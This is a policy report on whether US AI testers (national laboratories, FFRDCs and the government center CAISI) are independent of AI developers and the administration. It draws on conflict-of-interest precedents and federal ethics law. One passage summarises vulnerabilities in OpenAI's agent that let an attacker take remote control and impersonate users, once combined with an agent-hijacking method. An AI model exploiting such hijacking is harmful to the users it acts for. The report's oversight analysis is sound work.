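On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Most agencies had to stop at once, but the Pentagon had six months, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. The General Services Administration ended a deal that had made Claude available across the government at a low price. Staff at Livermore, Lawrence Berkeley and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, all FFRDCs, were among those using Claude, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). The Jet Propulsion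 Laboratory had just used it to help plan a rover's drive on Mars.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further, declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk and saying that no contractor doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with it. Many FFRDC operators are military contractors. *Can your lab still use Claude?* (Buntz, 2026) described compliance staff freezing new uses of Claude and separating accounts by contract while they tried to work out what the order covered.

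The Energy Department didn't cut off its laboratories immediately. An NNSA spokesperson said the department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). By July a court had temporarily blocked the phase-out. Dawn Zimmer, the department's chief information officer, told FedScoop that the department had been "grandfathered in" because it bought Claude in 2024, and that it would wait to see how the case ended.

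Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government-wide ban and one of the supply-chain designations were unlawful. She found that the administration had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). But Anthropic's challenge to another Pentagon designation, made under a different law, was still before an appeals court in early September. A Pentagon official insisted that the company was still a designated risk, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). That left defense centers with less certainty than the Energy Department's laboratories. By October, Anthropic was among the companies contributing to the Genesis consortium.

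It is unclear from the NNSA's statement to Salem and the later coverage whether the nuclear-risk tests of Claude continued during the dispute. An order to stop all use, taken literally, would have prevented a laboratory from checking whether Claude could help someone build a nuclear bomb, while the public went on using it. The developer had no part in that decision. The problem was the laboratory's lack of independence from its sponsor, and a contractor-run laboratory had little protection against such an order.

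The order may have made the laboratories slightly more independent of developers, though. The Energy Department learned from it that relying on one supplier was risky, so it added more. A laboratory with three models loses less if it offends one of the companies.

### Which of these ties could bias a test?

A useful question to ask about each tie is what the center would lose if it reported something the developer didn't like.

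| Relationship | The center's role | Money disclosed | What a harsh finding might cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos and OpenAI | Tester, research partner and user | Laboratory funds paid for the biology study; nothing on Venado | Newer models and expert help for a machine that three laboratories share |
| NNSA, its laboratories and Anthropic | Tester and research partner | None | Early access, and the reputation of a joint safeguard |
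| Livermore and Anthropic | Customer | None | Probably little, while other models are available |
| Genesis consortium members | Research partner and recipient | $2.4 billion in pledges, including $200 million from OpenAI | Future credits and partners for grant applications |
| Software Engineering Institute and OpenAI | Research partner | None | Help from the company on later studies |

The Los Alamos arrangement is the most worrying. OpenAI supplies a model for classified weapons research, advises on its use and helps with a study of its risks. Moving that work to a competitor's model would take time, because each new model needs approval and installation on a secure machine. That delay gives a laboratory director a reason to avoid upsetting OpenAI, even if the company never makes a threat.

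Livermore's subscription is less of a concern than the Genesis credits. A paying customer normally wants to know about a product's faults and can buy something else. A developer that gives away computing credits can stop at any time and owes no explanation, so the credits seem more likely to affect a laboratory's judgment than a purchase of the same value, especially if a team has built its research around them.

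However, Triad, which runs Los Alamos, gets none of these benefits as profit. Its fee comes from the Energy Department, and OpenAI's models don't add to it directly. The rules on impaired objectivity are mostly about a contractor's financial interests, so a lawyer could argue that free tools for government research create no conflict at all, even though the scientists would want to keep them. That argument would be weaker if the department rewarded operators for attracting AI partners, since a good relationship with OpenAI would then be worth money to Triad.

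The stronger defense of joint work is that good testing is impossible without it. Anthropic's staff aren't allowed to know most of what the NNSA knows about weapons, and before the collaboration the NNSA had no way to see how a safeguard performed on real Claude conversations. The biology study needed people who could run a laboratory and people who understood the model. Its finding about the imaginary red button came from watching novices use ChatGPT at a bench, and no written test would have revealed it. Scientists who use a model every day also learn how to get the best results from it, and testers who can't do that will underestimate what a determined criminal could do.

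That defense justifies early access, technical help and shared safeguards, but not everything in the table. OpenAI could have lent Los Alamos a model for the biology study without also supplying one for Venado, and a laboratory can learn to use Claude by paying for it. Where a laboratory needs a developer's models for its science, the sponsor could at least assign the safety test to people whose budgets and projects don't depend on that developer. Without seeing the contracts, outsiders can't tell whether any sponsor has done this.

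## Have the rules kept research centers neutral in past conflicts?

The rules have only partly kept research centers neutral. In two of the best-documented breaches at FFRDCs, the rules already forbade what happened, but nobody at the center or its sponsor enforced them at the time. The Washington Post exposed the first, and the second came to light when inspectors examined a consultant's bills. The closest precedent for AI testing has a better record. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's nuclear plants, had to judge an Energy Department project, it set up its own research center to avoid relying on the department's laboratories.

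### The F-22 studies and the missile-launcher company

In January 2006, the Defense Department asked the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that runs three FFRDCs, whether buying 60 F-22 fighters under one three-year contract would save money compared with signing a new contract every year. IDA had finished an estimate of the plane's costs the previous summer. Its president, the retired admiral Dennis Blair, was a paid director of EDO Corporation, which made the F-22's missile launchers. He also sat on the board of Tyco, which sold small electronic parts for the plane, though he told investigators he hadn't known about those sales at the time.

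IDA's agreement with the department called for "unquestioned objectivity" and a rigorous written policy on conflicts of interest. Its handbook told employees to disqualify themselves from any work related to their outside business interests. According to the DoD Office of the Inspector General's *Alleged Conflict of Interest* (2006), Blair had agreed with the committee that hired him as president to stay out of studies involving EDO. In December 2005, he stayed out of a study of equipment for jamming roadside bombs. But he joined a senior review group for the F-22 cost estimate, and he didn't disqualify himself from either F-22 study.

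He made that decision without consulting anyone at IDA. He reasoned that the estimate was only one influence on how many planes the government would buy, that EDO supplied just one subsystem, the launchers, and that as president he was responsible for the quality of an important study. The launchers made up less than half of 1 percent of the planes' purchase cost and less than 3 percent of EDO's sales. These would have been sensible points to raise with an ethics officer.

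Blair followed IDA's disclosure procedure and listed both directorships every year. However, IDA's general counsel sent the summary of the trustees' forms only to the chairman of the board and to Blair himself, who was IDA's president.

On July 25, 2006, the Washington Post reported his ties to EDO. The Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, also publicized them in *The "I" Doesn't Stand for "Independent"*, which counted 31,787 EDO shares and stock options. Three senators, including John McCain, then asked the Defense Department for an independent review.

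In November, the DoD Office of the Inspector General concluded that Blair had violated IDA's conflict-of-interest standards, but that the violation had "no impact" on either study. Investigators had interviewed him and ten other witnesses, including six analysts who worked on both studies. The analysts remembered some encouraging remarks at a kickoff meeting and very little from the review sessions. Blair had signed the task order for the second study, received progress reports and read the result.

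That conclusion is plausible. *Stepping Down Anyway*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that an IDA researcher pointed out that the institute had found the Air Force's estimate of the savings too high, which would be odd for a study slanted toward EDO. But the evidence about Blair's influence was mostly testimony. An analyst who knew about Blair's EDO directorship might have favored the company in a close judgment without being told to, and interviews are a poor way to detect that.

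The study also mattered. By law, the Air Force had to show that a multiyear contract would bring substantial savings, and it relied entirely on IDA's analysis to do so, citing about $225 million. (The department had formally decided to seek the multiyear contract a month before it ordered the study, so it may have wanted support more than advice.)

Blair left EDO's board, gave his shares to charity, forfeited his options and resigned from IDA, all before the inspector general's office issued its report. The office found that IDA's oversight had been too weak to notice or correct the breach. It noted that IDA was taking steps to improve its ethics program and made no recommendations. In January 2009, President-elect Obama picked Blair as director of national intelligence. The Washington Times (2009) reported that POGO questioned the choice.

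The Defense Department's restriction on shared board seats didn't help here, because the department had approved IDA's conflict-of-interest policy for board members, and Blair complied with it as a trustee. He had disclosed both directorships, and nobody alleged that he took part in board business involving either company. He broke only the separate policy for employees, which the restriction doesn't cover.

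### How Sandia used laboratory money to keep its contract

Sandia Corporation, the subsidiary of the arms maker Lockheed Martin that then ran Sandia National Laboratories, had a different sort of conflict. Its duty was to serve the Energy Department, but it also wanted the department to renew its contract, worth about $2.4 billion a year, without inviting other bids.

In 2009 Sandia formed a team to win a contract extension, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Attempts by Sandia National Laboratories to Influence Congress and Federal Officials* (2014). The team hoped for seven more years, then perhaps another twelve. If the department insisted on a competition, the team planned to help Lockheed win it, partly by trying to influence the criteria for judging the bids. Influencing the criteria would have been a ground-rules conflict of the kind the GAO described in the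 Aetna case.

The team drew up a "Contact Plan" of people who could influence the decision, with Energy Secretary Steven Chu as the main target. One of its three consultants was the firm of Heather Wilson, a former member of Congress. Notes from a meeting with her firm include suggestions that Lockheed lobby Congress aggressively but keep a low profile, and that the team find former colleagues of Chu's at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory who might speak to him in support. Over the next two years, officials from the laboratory and Lockheed met members of Congress and the head of the NNSA to argue against a competition.

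Lockheed could have paid for much of this with its own money, but the laboratory used federal contract funds. A federal statute bars contractors from spending appropriated funds to influence officials or members of Congress about extending a contract, and the FAR doesn't let them bill the government for improper attempts to influence it.

Sandia argued that the FFRDC rules entitled it to show that it was meeting its sponsor's needs, and that it had only supplied information on the merits. The FAR gives this defense some support, since it allows a contractor to volunteer information that an agency needs for an informed decision, as long as the agency hasn't yet formally asked for bids. But the DOE Office of Inspector General found that Sandia's plan went far beyond that. Sandia's own lawyer had warned in 2004 that neither the laboratory nor the NNSA could tolerate "even the suspicion" that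 it was helping in a competition at the contract's expense. In a 2010 email, a laboratory official wrote that Sandia had used its operating money in the same way to secure its extensions in 1998 and 2003.

The department had therefore apparently paid for three such campaigns before it noticed any of them. An inspection of consulting contracts, including Wilson's, prompted the NNSA's field office at Sandia to read documents from 2009 to 2011, and in March 2013 the office alleged improper lobbying. The inspector general published a summary in November 2014. A fuller version, still heavily redacted, came out only after an appeal under the Freedom of Information Act, according to E&E News' *IG sheds more light on lobbying for Sandia contract*. Time noted that the November summary had left out a sentence suggesting that Sandia felt empowered by its earlier misuse of federal money.

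In August 2015, Sandia Corporation agreed to pay the Justice Department about $4.8 million to settle claims under the lobbying statute and the False Claims Act, without any finding of liability. That is about 0.2 percent of one year's contract value. By then the Energy Department had again extended the operator's contract without competition, for two years with an option for a third, to give itself time to prepare for bids. Lockheed lost the contract to a Honeywell subsidiary in 2017, which cost it far more than the settlement. But the department had announced the competition eight months before the inspector general reported, so it's hard to call the loss a punishment.

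The Sandia case did not involve a test result, but it matters for AI testing because it shows how far an operator may go to please people who can influence its contract renewal. A laboratory drawing up a similar contact plan today might well include the head of an AI company whom the Energy Secretary listens to. The laboratory would then have a strong reason not to publish an alarming test of that company's model.

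### The NRC's own center for nuclear waste

Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, the Energy Department was to build an underground repository for the country's most radioactive waste, and the NRC was to decide whether to license it. Much of the relevant expertise was at the national laboratories, which the department sponsored. One of them, Sandia, later led the scientific work for the department's application to build at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. If the NRC had asked Sandia whether the repository would be safe, Sandia would have been judging its own work.

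The NRC's staff had foreseen the problem by 1985. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Oversight of the Federally Funded* (2023) quotes their two concerns: its contractors had to be free of conflicts with every party to the licensing hearings and had to stay for the 20 years or more that the process might take. In October 1987, the NRC hired the Southwest Research Institute, a nonprofit in San Antonio, to run the Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses as an FFRDC. *Road to NRC's Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses*, a 1987 conference paper, called the process "long and arduous".

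The institute also does research and testing for industry. In *CNWRA*, the center describes itself as a separate business entity of the institute, which would fit the FAR's requirement for an identifiably separate unit. But the NRC's contracting rule, *Organizational Conflicts of Interest*, is stricter and takes precedence over FAR subpart 9.5. Under the NRC rule, a company can't avoid a conflict by pointing to its separate divisions. In one of the rule's examples, one division of a company offers to help the NRC review license applications while another does similar work for an applicant. The NRC would turn the company down unless the agency had no reasonable alternative and granted a waiver.

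Other examples deal with the sums involved, on which the FAR gives no guidance. A company with a $100 million contract to install turbines at a nuclear plant normally couldn't join a $75,000 NRC inspection there, even if the inspection had nothing to do with turbines, because it might feel loyal to the plant's owner. But a company nearing the end of a $5 million NRC contract could seek $100,000 of unrelated work from the same owner. A contractor that has analyzed leaks at one of a utility's plants for the NRC must wait a year before doing the same analysis for the utility at another plant. The NRC also considers a contractor's reputation for resisting temptation irrelevant.

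By this logic, a university with a $20 million research contract from an AI developer would normally be ineligible to do a $2 million government test of that developer's model, even if different departments did the two jobs. Under the general rules in the FAR, a contracting officer would decide whether the university could do the test.

The NRC can waive its rule only if the work is vital to its program, nobody without a conflict can do it satisfactorily, and the NRC can neutralize the conflict through contract terms or technical review. It must also put the justification in its public document room. The general waiver in the FAR has none of these conditions.

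### What audits of the center checked

The NRC and its research center have long described the center's neutrality in strong terms. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's federally funded research and development center*, an early paper from the NRC's waste division, calls the contract "designed to preclude conflict-of-interest". *Independent, Objective, and Transparent Regulatory Decision Making*, an abstract for a 2009 geology conference, says the center's experts undergo "stringent conflict of interest screenings". Auditors have published much less about whether these safeguards worked.

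The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of NRC’s Oversight of the Agency’s Federally Funded Research and Development* (2018) examined how the NRC had justified renewing the contract. The FAR required the NRC to assess the center's objectivity and independence, which it did mostly by citing records of its Center Review Group's meetings. The auditors found gaps in the renewal documents but accepted them after the NRC added to them. They evidently checked whether the NRC had documented an assessment, not whether any of the center's advice was biased.

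The NRC said it would stop holding the review group's meetings. Instead, senior managers would meet twice a year to discuss the center's efficiency and effectiveness, and staff would complete the usual annual rating of a contractor's performance. Neither arrangement seems designed to find a conflict of interest, though both may be good management.

The 2018 auditors did find sloppy administration. The institute's invoices gave no hourly rates and described all direct labor as "SwRI labor", although the center's own staff had done it. Only one of the 32 officials who supervised the work for the NRC had received written authority before it began. None of this is evidence of bias, but a sponsor will find it hard to keep a center separate from its parent if it can't tell from a bill which of them did the work.

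Five years later, the NRC Office of the Inspector General again accepted the renewal. Its only finding was that the NRC had been slow to settle old bills. The institute said the agency owed it $599,414 on 89 finished tasks.

### How the center lost its main job

The center's work depended heavily on one licensing case, Yucca Mountain. In 2007 the NRC renewed the center's contract for $123 million over five years, according to SwRI (2007), the institute that runs the center. That is nearly $25 million a year, about two and a half times CAISSI's entire budget. The Energy Department applied for the Yucca Mountain license in June 2008. The Obama administration then decided to abandon the project, and in 2010 the NRC's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, told the staff to start closing the review.

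In 2013, a federal appeals court ordered the NRC to resume the review, but Congress had already stopped funding it. The center's independence from the Energy Department had not protected it from a decision by its own sponsor.

Without its main task, the center took on other work for the NRC, such as fire safety and environmental reviews. The NRC Office of the Inspector General reported in 2018 that this other work had exceeded the work under the center's charter since 2016. The NRC's lawyers had decided that the agency could assign the extra work without competition to preserve the center's expertise. Even so, the institute lost $600,000 on the center in fiscal year 2021 and $1.5 million in 2022.

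In 2024 the center was still working for the NRC under two contracts, one for its charter work and another for everything else (NRC, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff Observation of the Calendar Year 2024 Center*, 2024). The NRC founded the center to be independent of the parties to a license, but SwRI now advertises the center's help to companies that run nuclear facilities as well as to their regulators (SwRI, *Engineering and Technical Support for Risk-informed License Applications*). The NRC's rule should stop the center from advising both sides on the same matter. An AI testing center that lost its funding would have the same reason to seek work from developers.

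Copying the NRC's approach would also take time. The overhauled FAR text that the NRC adopted in August 2025 requires an agency to allow 90 days for public comment before it establishes or modifies an FFRDC, according to *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 35 in Support of Executive Order* (Stevenson, 2025).

### When the national laboratories are the only experts

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) never stopped using the national laboratories. It had 186 active agreements with them in July 2009, worth about $365 million. Conflicts arise regularly because the laboratories also work for companies that the NRC regulates, and because the Energy Department, which oversees the laboratories, sometimes needs an NRC license.

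Section 170A of the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress added in 1978, is stricter than most conflict-of-interest law. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission may not sign a contract unless it finds that a conflict is unlikely or that the contract's conditions avoid it. If the conflict can't be avoided, the commission may sign only if the contract is in the country's best interests and includes conditions to mitigate the conflict.

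In 2005, Congress made an exception for the laboratories. Under 42 U.S.C. § 2210a, the NRC may now hire the Energy Department or the operator of a department facility "notwithstanding any conflict of interest". The NRC's auditors say the exception is for extraordinary cases in which the NRC can't mitigate the conflict, and that the agency must record an adequate justification before leaving the conflict in place.

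A staff paper from six years earlier, *Organizational Conflict of Interest Regarding Department of Energy Laboratories* (Travers, 1999), helps to explain why the NRC might want such an exception. The NRC was considering whether to regulate more of the Energy Department's sites, which would have given the laboratories many more conflicts. The paper describes a search for replacements for the laboratories in 28 technical areas. The NRC advertised, and 72 companies and universities replied.

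The staff found technically capable alternatives in 24 of the 28 areas, but none in the other four, which included fire protection and the behavior of nuclear fuel. In seven of the 24, every alternative had a potential conflict of its own, leaving 17 areas in which at least one capable alternative seemed to have no conflict. In criticality safety, the prevention of accidental chain reactions, all the companies that replied could do the work, but all had a significant potential conflict because they had worked extensively at the Energy Department's nuclear sites.

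Travers expected some of these potential conflicts to disappear on closer inspection. He thought the existing procedures would be adequate, though the NRC might need significantly more waivers. AI testing has a similar difficulty, since people usually learn to evaluate frontier models by working for a developer or with its help. Excluding everyone with such a connection could leave an agency with neutral testers who lack the necessary skill.

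When NRC staff found that a laboratory had a significant conflict in reviewing spent fuel, they gave the work to the NRC's separate center. But the center's charter limited what other work it could take on.

The NRC hires the laboratories through agreements with other government agencies, which the contracting rule with the turbine example doesn't cover. It uses an internal directive for those agreements. Under the directive, a project manager must look for conflicts before placing the work, and only the agency's top staff official can approve a waiver (NRC, 2017).

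The NRC Office of the Inspector General checked a random sample of 37 agreements for its *Audit of NRC's Management of Agreements with Department of Energy Laboratories* (2010). It found that 35 of the files addressed whether there was a conflict of interest. Six of these involved a potential conflict, and the NRC had waived its rules for three of them. The office concluded that the NRC was complying with section 170A.

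The auditors' finding is better evidence than most sponsors can offer, because they drew a random sample instead of waiting for a scandal. But they were checking files, and a laboratory can be biased even when its waiver is in order. They also found that 32 of the 38 written justifications for using a laboratory showed no sign that NRC staff had considered whether a company could do the work. Staff who don't look for an alternative without a conflict can easily conclude that there isn't one.

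### What sponsors catch, and what they miss

The GAO report *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Management and Oversight of Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (2008) covered eight FFRDCs and the four departments that sponsored them. The Defense Department had tightened its policy on employees' personal conflicts in January 2007, after the Blair case, and the Energy Department also had specific requirements. The GAO found that the policies at Homeland Security and Health and Human Services were too vague to ensure that operators would handle such conflicts consistently, and recommended that both departments make them more specific.

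This review is 18 years old, and the GAO based it on documents and interviews. It shows which departments had written better rules by 2008, but not how often a sponsor overlooked a conflict.

In the IDA and Sandia cases, people inside the organization already had the important facts. IDA's general counsel had Blair's disclosure forms, and Sandia's lawyer had explained the risk in writing. The sponsors' periodic reviews evidently uncovered neither problem. Journalists also broke the story of the RAND grants. If a laboratory's parent signed a research contract with an AI company, the sponsor might have the paperwork and still not consider the contract when ordering a test.

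Penalties depended on whether the center had improperly charged the government. Sandia had charged its lobbying to a federal contract, so the Justice Department could demand money under the False Claims Act. Blair's conflict didn't produce an improper charge, and the inspector general reported no penalty against IDA. A laboratory that tested a research partner's AI model too leniently would probably be in IDA's position. The government would have received the test it paid for, and it would be very hard to prove that a neutral tester would have reported worse results.

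These cases don't show how often the rules fail. IDA alone was doing about 300 studies a year under Blair, and there are about forty FFRDCs, so a few known breaches over several decades could mean that conflicts are rare or that hardly anyone looks for them. Cases also become public more easily when outsiders can check the facts. EDO was publicly traded, and its Securities and Exchange Commission filings recorded the stock and options it gave Blair. A research contract between a university and a privately held AI company might leave no public record.

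## What protects an in-government institute from the companies it tests?

Federal ethics law protects an in-government institute fairly well against testers who have a personal stake in a company. A CAISSI employee who evaluates a model from a company she owns shares in may be committing a crime, while an employee of a contractor-run laboratory who did the same would usually only be breaking her employer's rules. But the ethics laws apply to individuals, and no similar law stops the institute from becoming too dependent on a developer or the administration from controlling what the institute publishes. Most of the pressure on CAISSI that became public in 2026 came from the administration.

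### Shares, former employers and future jobs

Section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for an executive branch employee to participate "personally and substantially" in a particular government matter in which she knows she has a financial interest. Advising and investigating both count as participation, so an evaluator doesn't have to sign the final report to break the law. Her interests include those of her spouse, her minor children, her business partners, any organization where she is a director or employee, and any company she is negotiating with about a job. The maximum penalty is one year in prison, or five if the violation is willful.

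Suppose a CAISSI chemist is testing whether OpenAI's next model would help someone make a nerve agent, and an OpenAI manager offers her a job. If she starts to negotiate, she has to stop working on the test. The rule is valuable because evaluators are scarce and the companies pay far more than the government does. It does much less to protect the test when a chemist has no offer yet but hopes for one.

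The law allows exemptions for interests too small to matter. The regulations generally let an employee work on a matter involving a company if she and her immediate family own no more than $15,000 of its publicly traded shares. She could test a Microsoft model while owning $10,000 of Microsoft stock. The exemption doesn't cover shares in private companies, which matters because AI start-ups often pay their researchers partly in shares.

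Section 208 may not cover every safety test. The regulations require the matter to have a direct and predictable effect on the financial interest, and a lawyer could argue that a voluntary test doesn't, because CAISI can't stop a company from releasing its model. The argument is weaker when the government is a possible customer. According to NIST, the center has a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration to support evaluations of AI that agencies might buy. A bad result could reduce a developer's sales.

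The official who appointed an employee can waive the ban in advance. The employee must first disclose the interest fully, and the official must determine in writing that it isn't substantial enough to affect the integrity of her work. Anyone may ask for a copy of the waiver, though the agency can remove confidential details. A waiver of the FAR's conflict rules, by contrast, doesn't require a finding about the contractor's objectivity.

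*Personal and business relationships* (2025), the impartiality rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers ties that may not involve money. If an employee worked for a company within the past year, even as a consultant, and a reasonable person would question her impartiality, she should not take part in a specific matter involving that company. In one of the rule's examples, a Defense Department official leading tests of a new jet engine could justifiably conclude that he should step aside because his lifelong best friend runs the division that makes it. But an official testing a contractor's avionics could continue after his grown child took an unrelated human resources job with the contractor.

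The best-friend example is relevant to AI because evaluators and developers' staff often know each other from university or earlier jobs. The rule doesn't require employees to list their friendships, so it relies heavily on them to raise the problem themselves.

An agency's ethics official can also authorize an employee to work on a test despite doubts about their impartiality, if the government's interest in using the employee outweighs those doubts. One factor is how hard it would be to give the work to someone else, which would often favor authorization in a small institute with perhaps one or two specialists in chemical weapons. The official must put the authorization in writing only if the employee asks, so outsiders might never learn of it. However, a reputation for honesty doesn't count in the employee's favor, and the NRC takes the same position on its contractors.

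The one-year restriction is also short. A researcher who left Anthropic in January could be testing Claude the following January and discussing the results with her former teammates. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Extraordinary payments from former employers*, the period is two years if the company gave her an extraordinary payment before she joined the government.

Section 209 of the same title forbids a company to pay or top up a federal employee's government salary. It exempts unpaid staff and special government employees, who are usually temporary experts. A developer could therefore lend CAISSI an engineer and keep paying him, but section 208 would still bar him from testing his employer's model. Section 209 also does not block the CRADA arrangement described earlier, in which a federal laboratory hires people with a company's money.

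When an evaluator leaves, section 207 permanently bars her from representing her new employer before the government on specific matters she worked on. For matters that were only under her official responsibility in her last year, the ban lasts two years. Senior officials must also wait a year before contacting their old agency on a new employer's behalf to seek official action. None of this prevents an evaluator from taking a job at a developer whose model she has just tested. The law also exempts purely scientific or technical information that a former employee supplies under procedures the agency accepts, so she might soon be meeting with CAISI to explain the company's data.

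### How the duties of FFRDC employees differ

These laws mostly don't cover FFRDC employees, whose duties come from their employer's policies and contract. The FAR's rule on personal conflicts of interest among contractors' employees applies only to people who help agencies buy goods and services, and a safety test normally isn't a purchase.

| Situation | CAISSI employee | FFRDC employee |
|---|---|---|
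| She owns shares in the company | Probably a crime to work on the test, unless exempt or waived | Depends on the operator's policy |
| She worked there six months ago | Normally steps aside, unless authorized | Depends on the operator's policy |
| She is negotiating a job there | Probably a crime to work on the test without a waiver | Depends on the operator's policy |
| She joins the company after the test | May not represent it to the government on the same matter | Usually no federal restriction |
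| Her employer has a research contract with the company | No organizational conflict rule | FFRDC and organizational conflict rules apply |

An operator's conflict-of-interest policy can be as strict as the federal rules, but the penalty for breaking it is usually discipline or dismissal. A federal official who acted as Dennis Blair did in the F-22 studies would have risked prosecution, because section 208 treats the interests of any company an official helps to direct as the official's own.

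Prosecutors seldom bring section 208 cases. The law probably has most of its effect earlier, when an ethics official reads an employee's financial disclosure form and tells her to sell a conflicting investment. That review still gives CAISI an advantage over an FFRDC whose staff report their investments only to their own employer.

### Agencies have no conflict-of-interest rule of their own

The FAR's rules on organizational conflicts of interest cover contractors, and agencies have no equivalent. This is reasonable up to a point, because NIST has no shareholders, sells no AI products, and gets most of its money from Congress.

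But an agency can still depend on a company. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites an Axios report that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic had given only about 40 organizations access because the model was so good at hacking. Two months later, President Trump gave the NSA's director the power to decide which models count as covered frontier models. If a center run by MITRE relied on a scarce product and also judged it, its sponsor would have to consider whether the center's objectivity was impaired, but nobody has to make that assessment of the NSA.

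CAISI's mission also makes it harder to keep its distance from developers. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the center in 2025, he said it would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation in commercial AI. He also made it industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research. Having one contact saves companies from explaining their models to several agencies, but a center that is supposed to help companies and keep them talking to the government has a reason to avoid upsetting them.

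The United States had a similar problem with nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry until Congress split the agency in 1974 and gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The comparison is limited because CAISI has less power over AI companies than the Atomic Energy Commission had over reactors.

### What is public about the agreements with developers

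In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the center access to major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in May 2026. At that time, a spokesperson said the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. NIST said the renegotiated agreements reflected Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan.

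If these are ordinary memorandums of understanding, a developer could stop supplying models without breaking any law or contract. NIST's announcement doesn't specify whether a company must give notice before withdrawing, how long before a release it must hand over a model, or whether it may review a report. It also doesn't give the center a right to publish. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes "collaborative work" to test its models, assess their safeguards and reduce risks to national security and public safety. These sensible aims don't determine what happens when the company and the testers disagree.

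The center has published very little about American models. In late 2024 it and its British counterpart released joint evaluations of one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model. The model evaluations that NIST lists among the center's releases since then are mainly of Chinese models, including several from DeepSeek, although the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. CAISI was therefore publishing nothing about most American models well before the White House told it to stop publishing.

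Companies, rather than the institute, disclose some findings. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had disclosed two new vulnerabilities in its products after working with NIST. An attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems that OpenAI's agent could use during a session, and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. The flaws looked useless at first because of other safeguards, until researchers combined them with a known method of hijacking AI agents.

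OpenAI's disclosure is good evidence that the center can find serious faults in a partner's product, and that the partner doesn't always hide them. But OpenAI could decide when to announce the flaws and how to describe them. A company would find it much harder to disclose a flaw it couldn't fix.

### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the center. He lasted four days in the job, according to Axios. The Washington Post reported that the White House had him removed after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic, which was then fighting the administration in court over the military's use of Claude. Burns had joined Anthropic's technical staff in December 2024, according to MeriTalk's summary of the Post's story.

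The Commerce Department gave a milder account. An official told Mitchell that the department appreciated Burns's willingness to serve but had decided to go in a different direction. Mitchell's sources said the department selected Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the hiring process. The two accounts are compatible, because the official didn't say why the department had changed its mind.

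Choosing Burns, who had just left Anthropic, a frontier developer, created a conflict of interest. He would normally have had to stay out of tests of Claude for a year unless an ethics official authorized him to take part, and he would have needed a waiver to keep a large holding of Anthropic shares. A deputy could have supervised those tests, although that would have been awkward for a center with only five main partners.

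If the Post's account is right, though, the White House was more concerned with its dispute with Anthropic, Burns's former employer, than with developers' influence. Removing him cut one of the center's ties to Anthropic, but it also showed the remaining staff that they could lose their jobs over a connection to an unpopular company. That makes it harder for them to test that company's model fairly.

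### Chris Fall's three months as director

Fall was a less controversial choice to lead CAISI. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science during the first Trump administration, then spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, which operates FFRDCs. People can move between government testers and contractors, and take their contacts and ways of thinking with them.

He resigned in July. A Commerce Department official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment had always been temporary, though the department's April statement had described him simply as the center's next director. Arvind Raman, who had been NIST's director only since June 30, took over as acting head of the center. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but hadn't done so by early November, according to ABC News.

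Congress hasn't established the center in law or given its director a fixed term. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has proposed making it a permanent unit of NIST. For now, a Commerce Secretary can reorganize or rename it fairly easily. New federal employees usually serve at least a year of probation, during which their agency can dismiss them with little process.

### The order to stop publishing

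In June 2026, Trump administration officials told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the president's new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarizing a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources, identified National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials behind the directive. The center could still test models and share results within the government.

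The reported reason was concern that criminals could use advanced models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That concern is reasonable, since attackers could learn from a detailed report which model to use and how to get the best results from it. But the center could have reported how a model performed without releasing the questions or methods, as evaluators often do.

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House on June 26 to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd (2026) praised the center's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models and said the reports helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He also argued that private researchers and developers benefit from seeing the government's results. He addressed his letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and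 Technology Policy. Lutnick, who was formally in charge of the center, received only a copy.

The center still publishes some of its research, so the Associated Press's November report that it had stopped isn't quite accurate. On July 17, NIST (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The assessment compared the most capable Chinese and American models over time and found GLM-5.2 potentially harder to hijack than other Chinese models with downloadable weights. The center's later releases include a joint assessment with Britain of the Chinese model Kimi K3 and a page on the next version of GLM.

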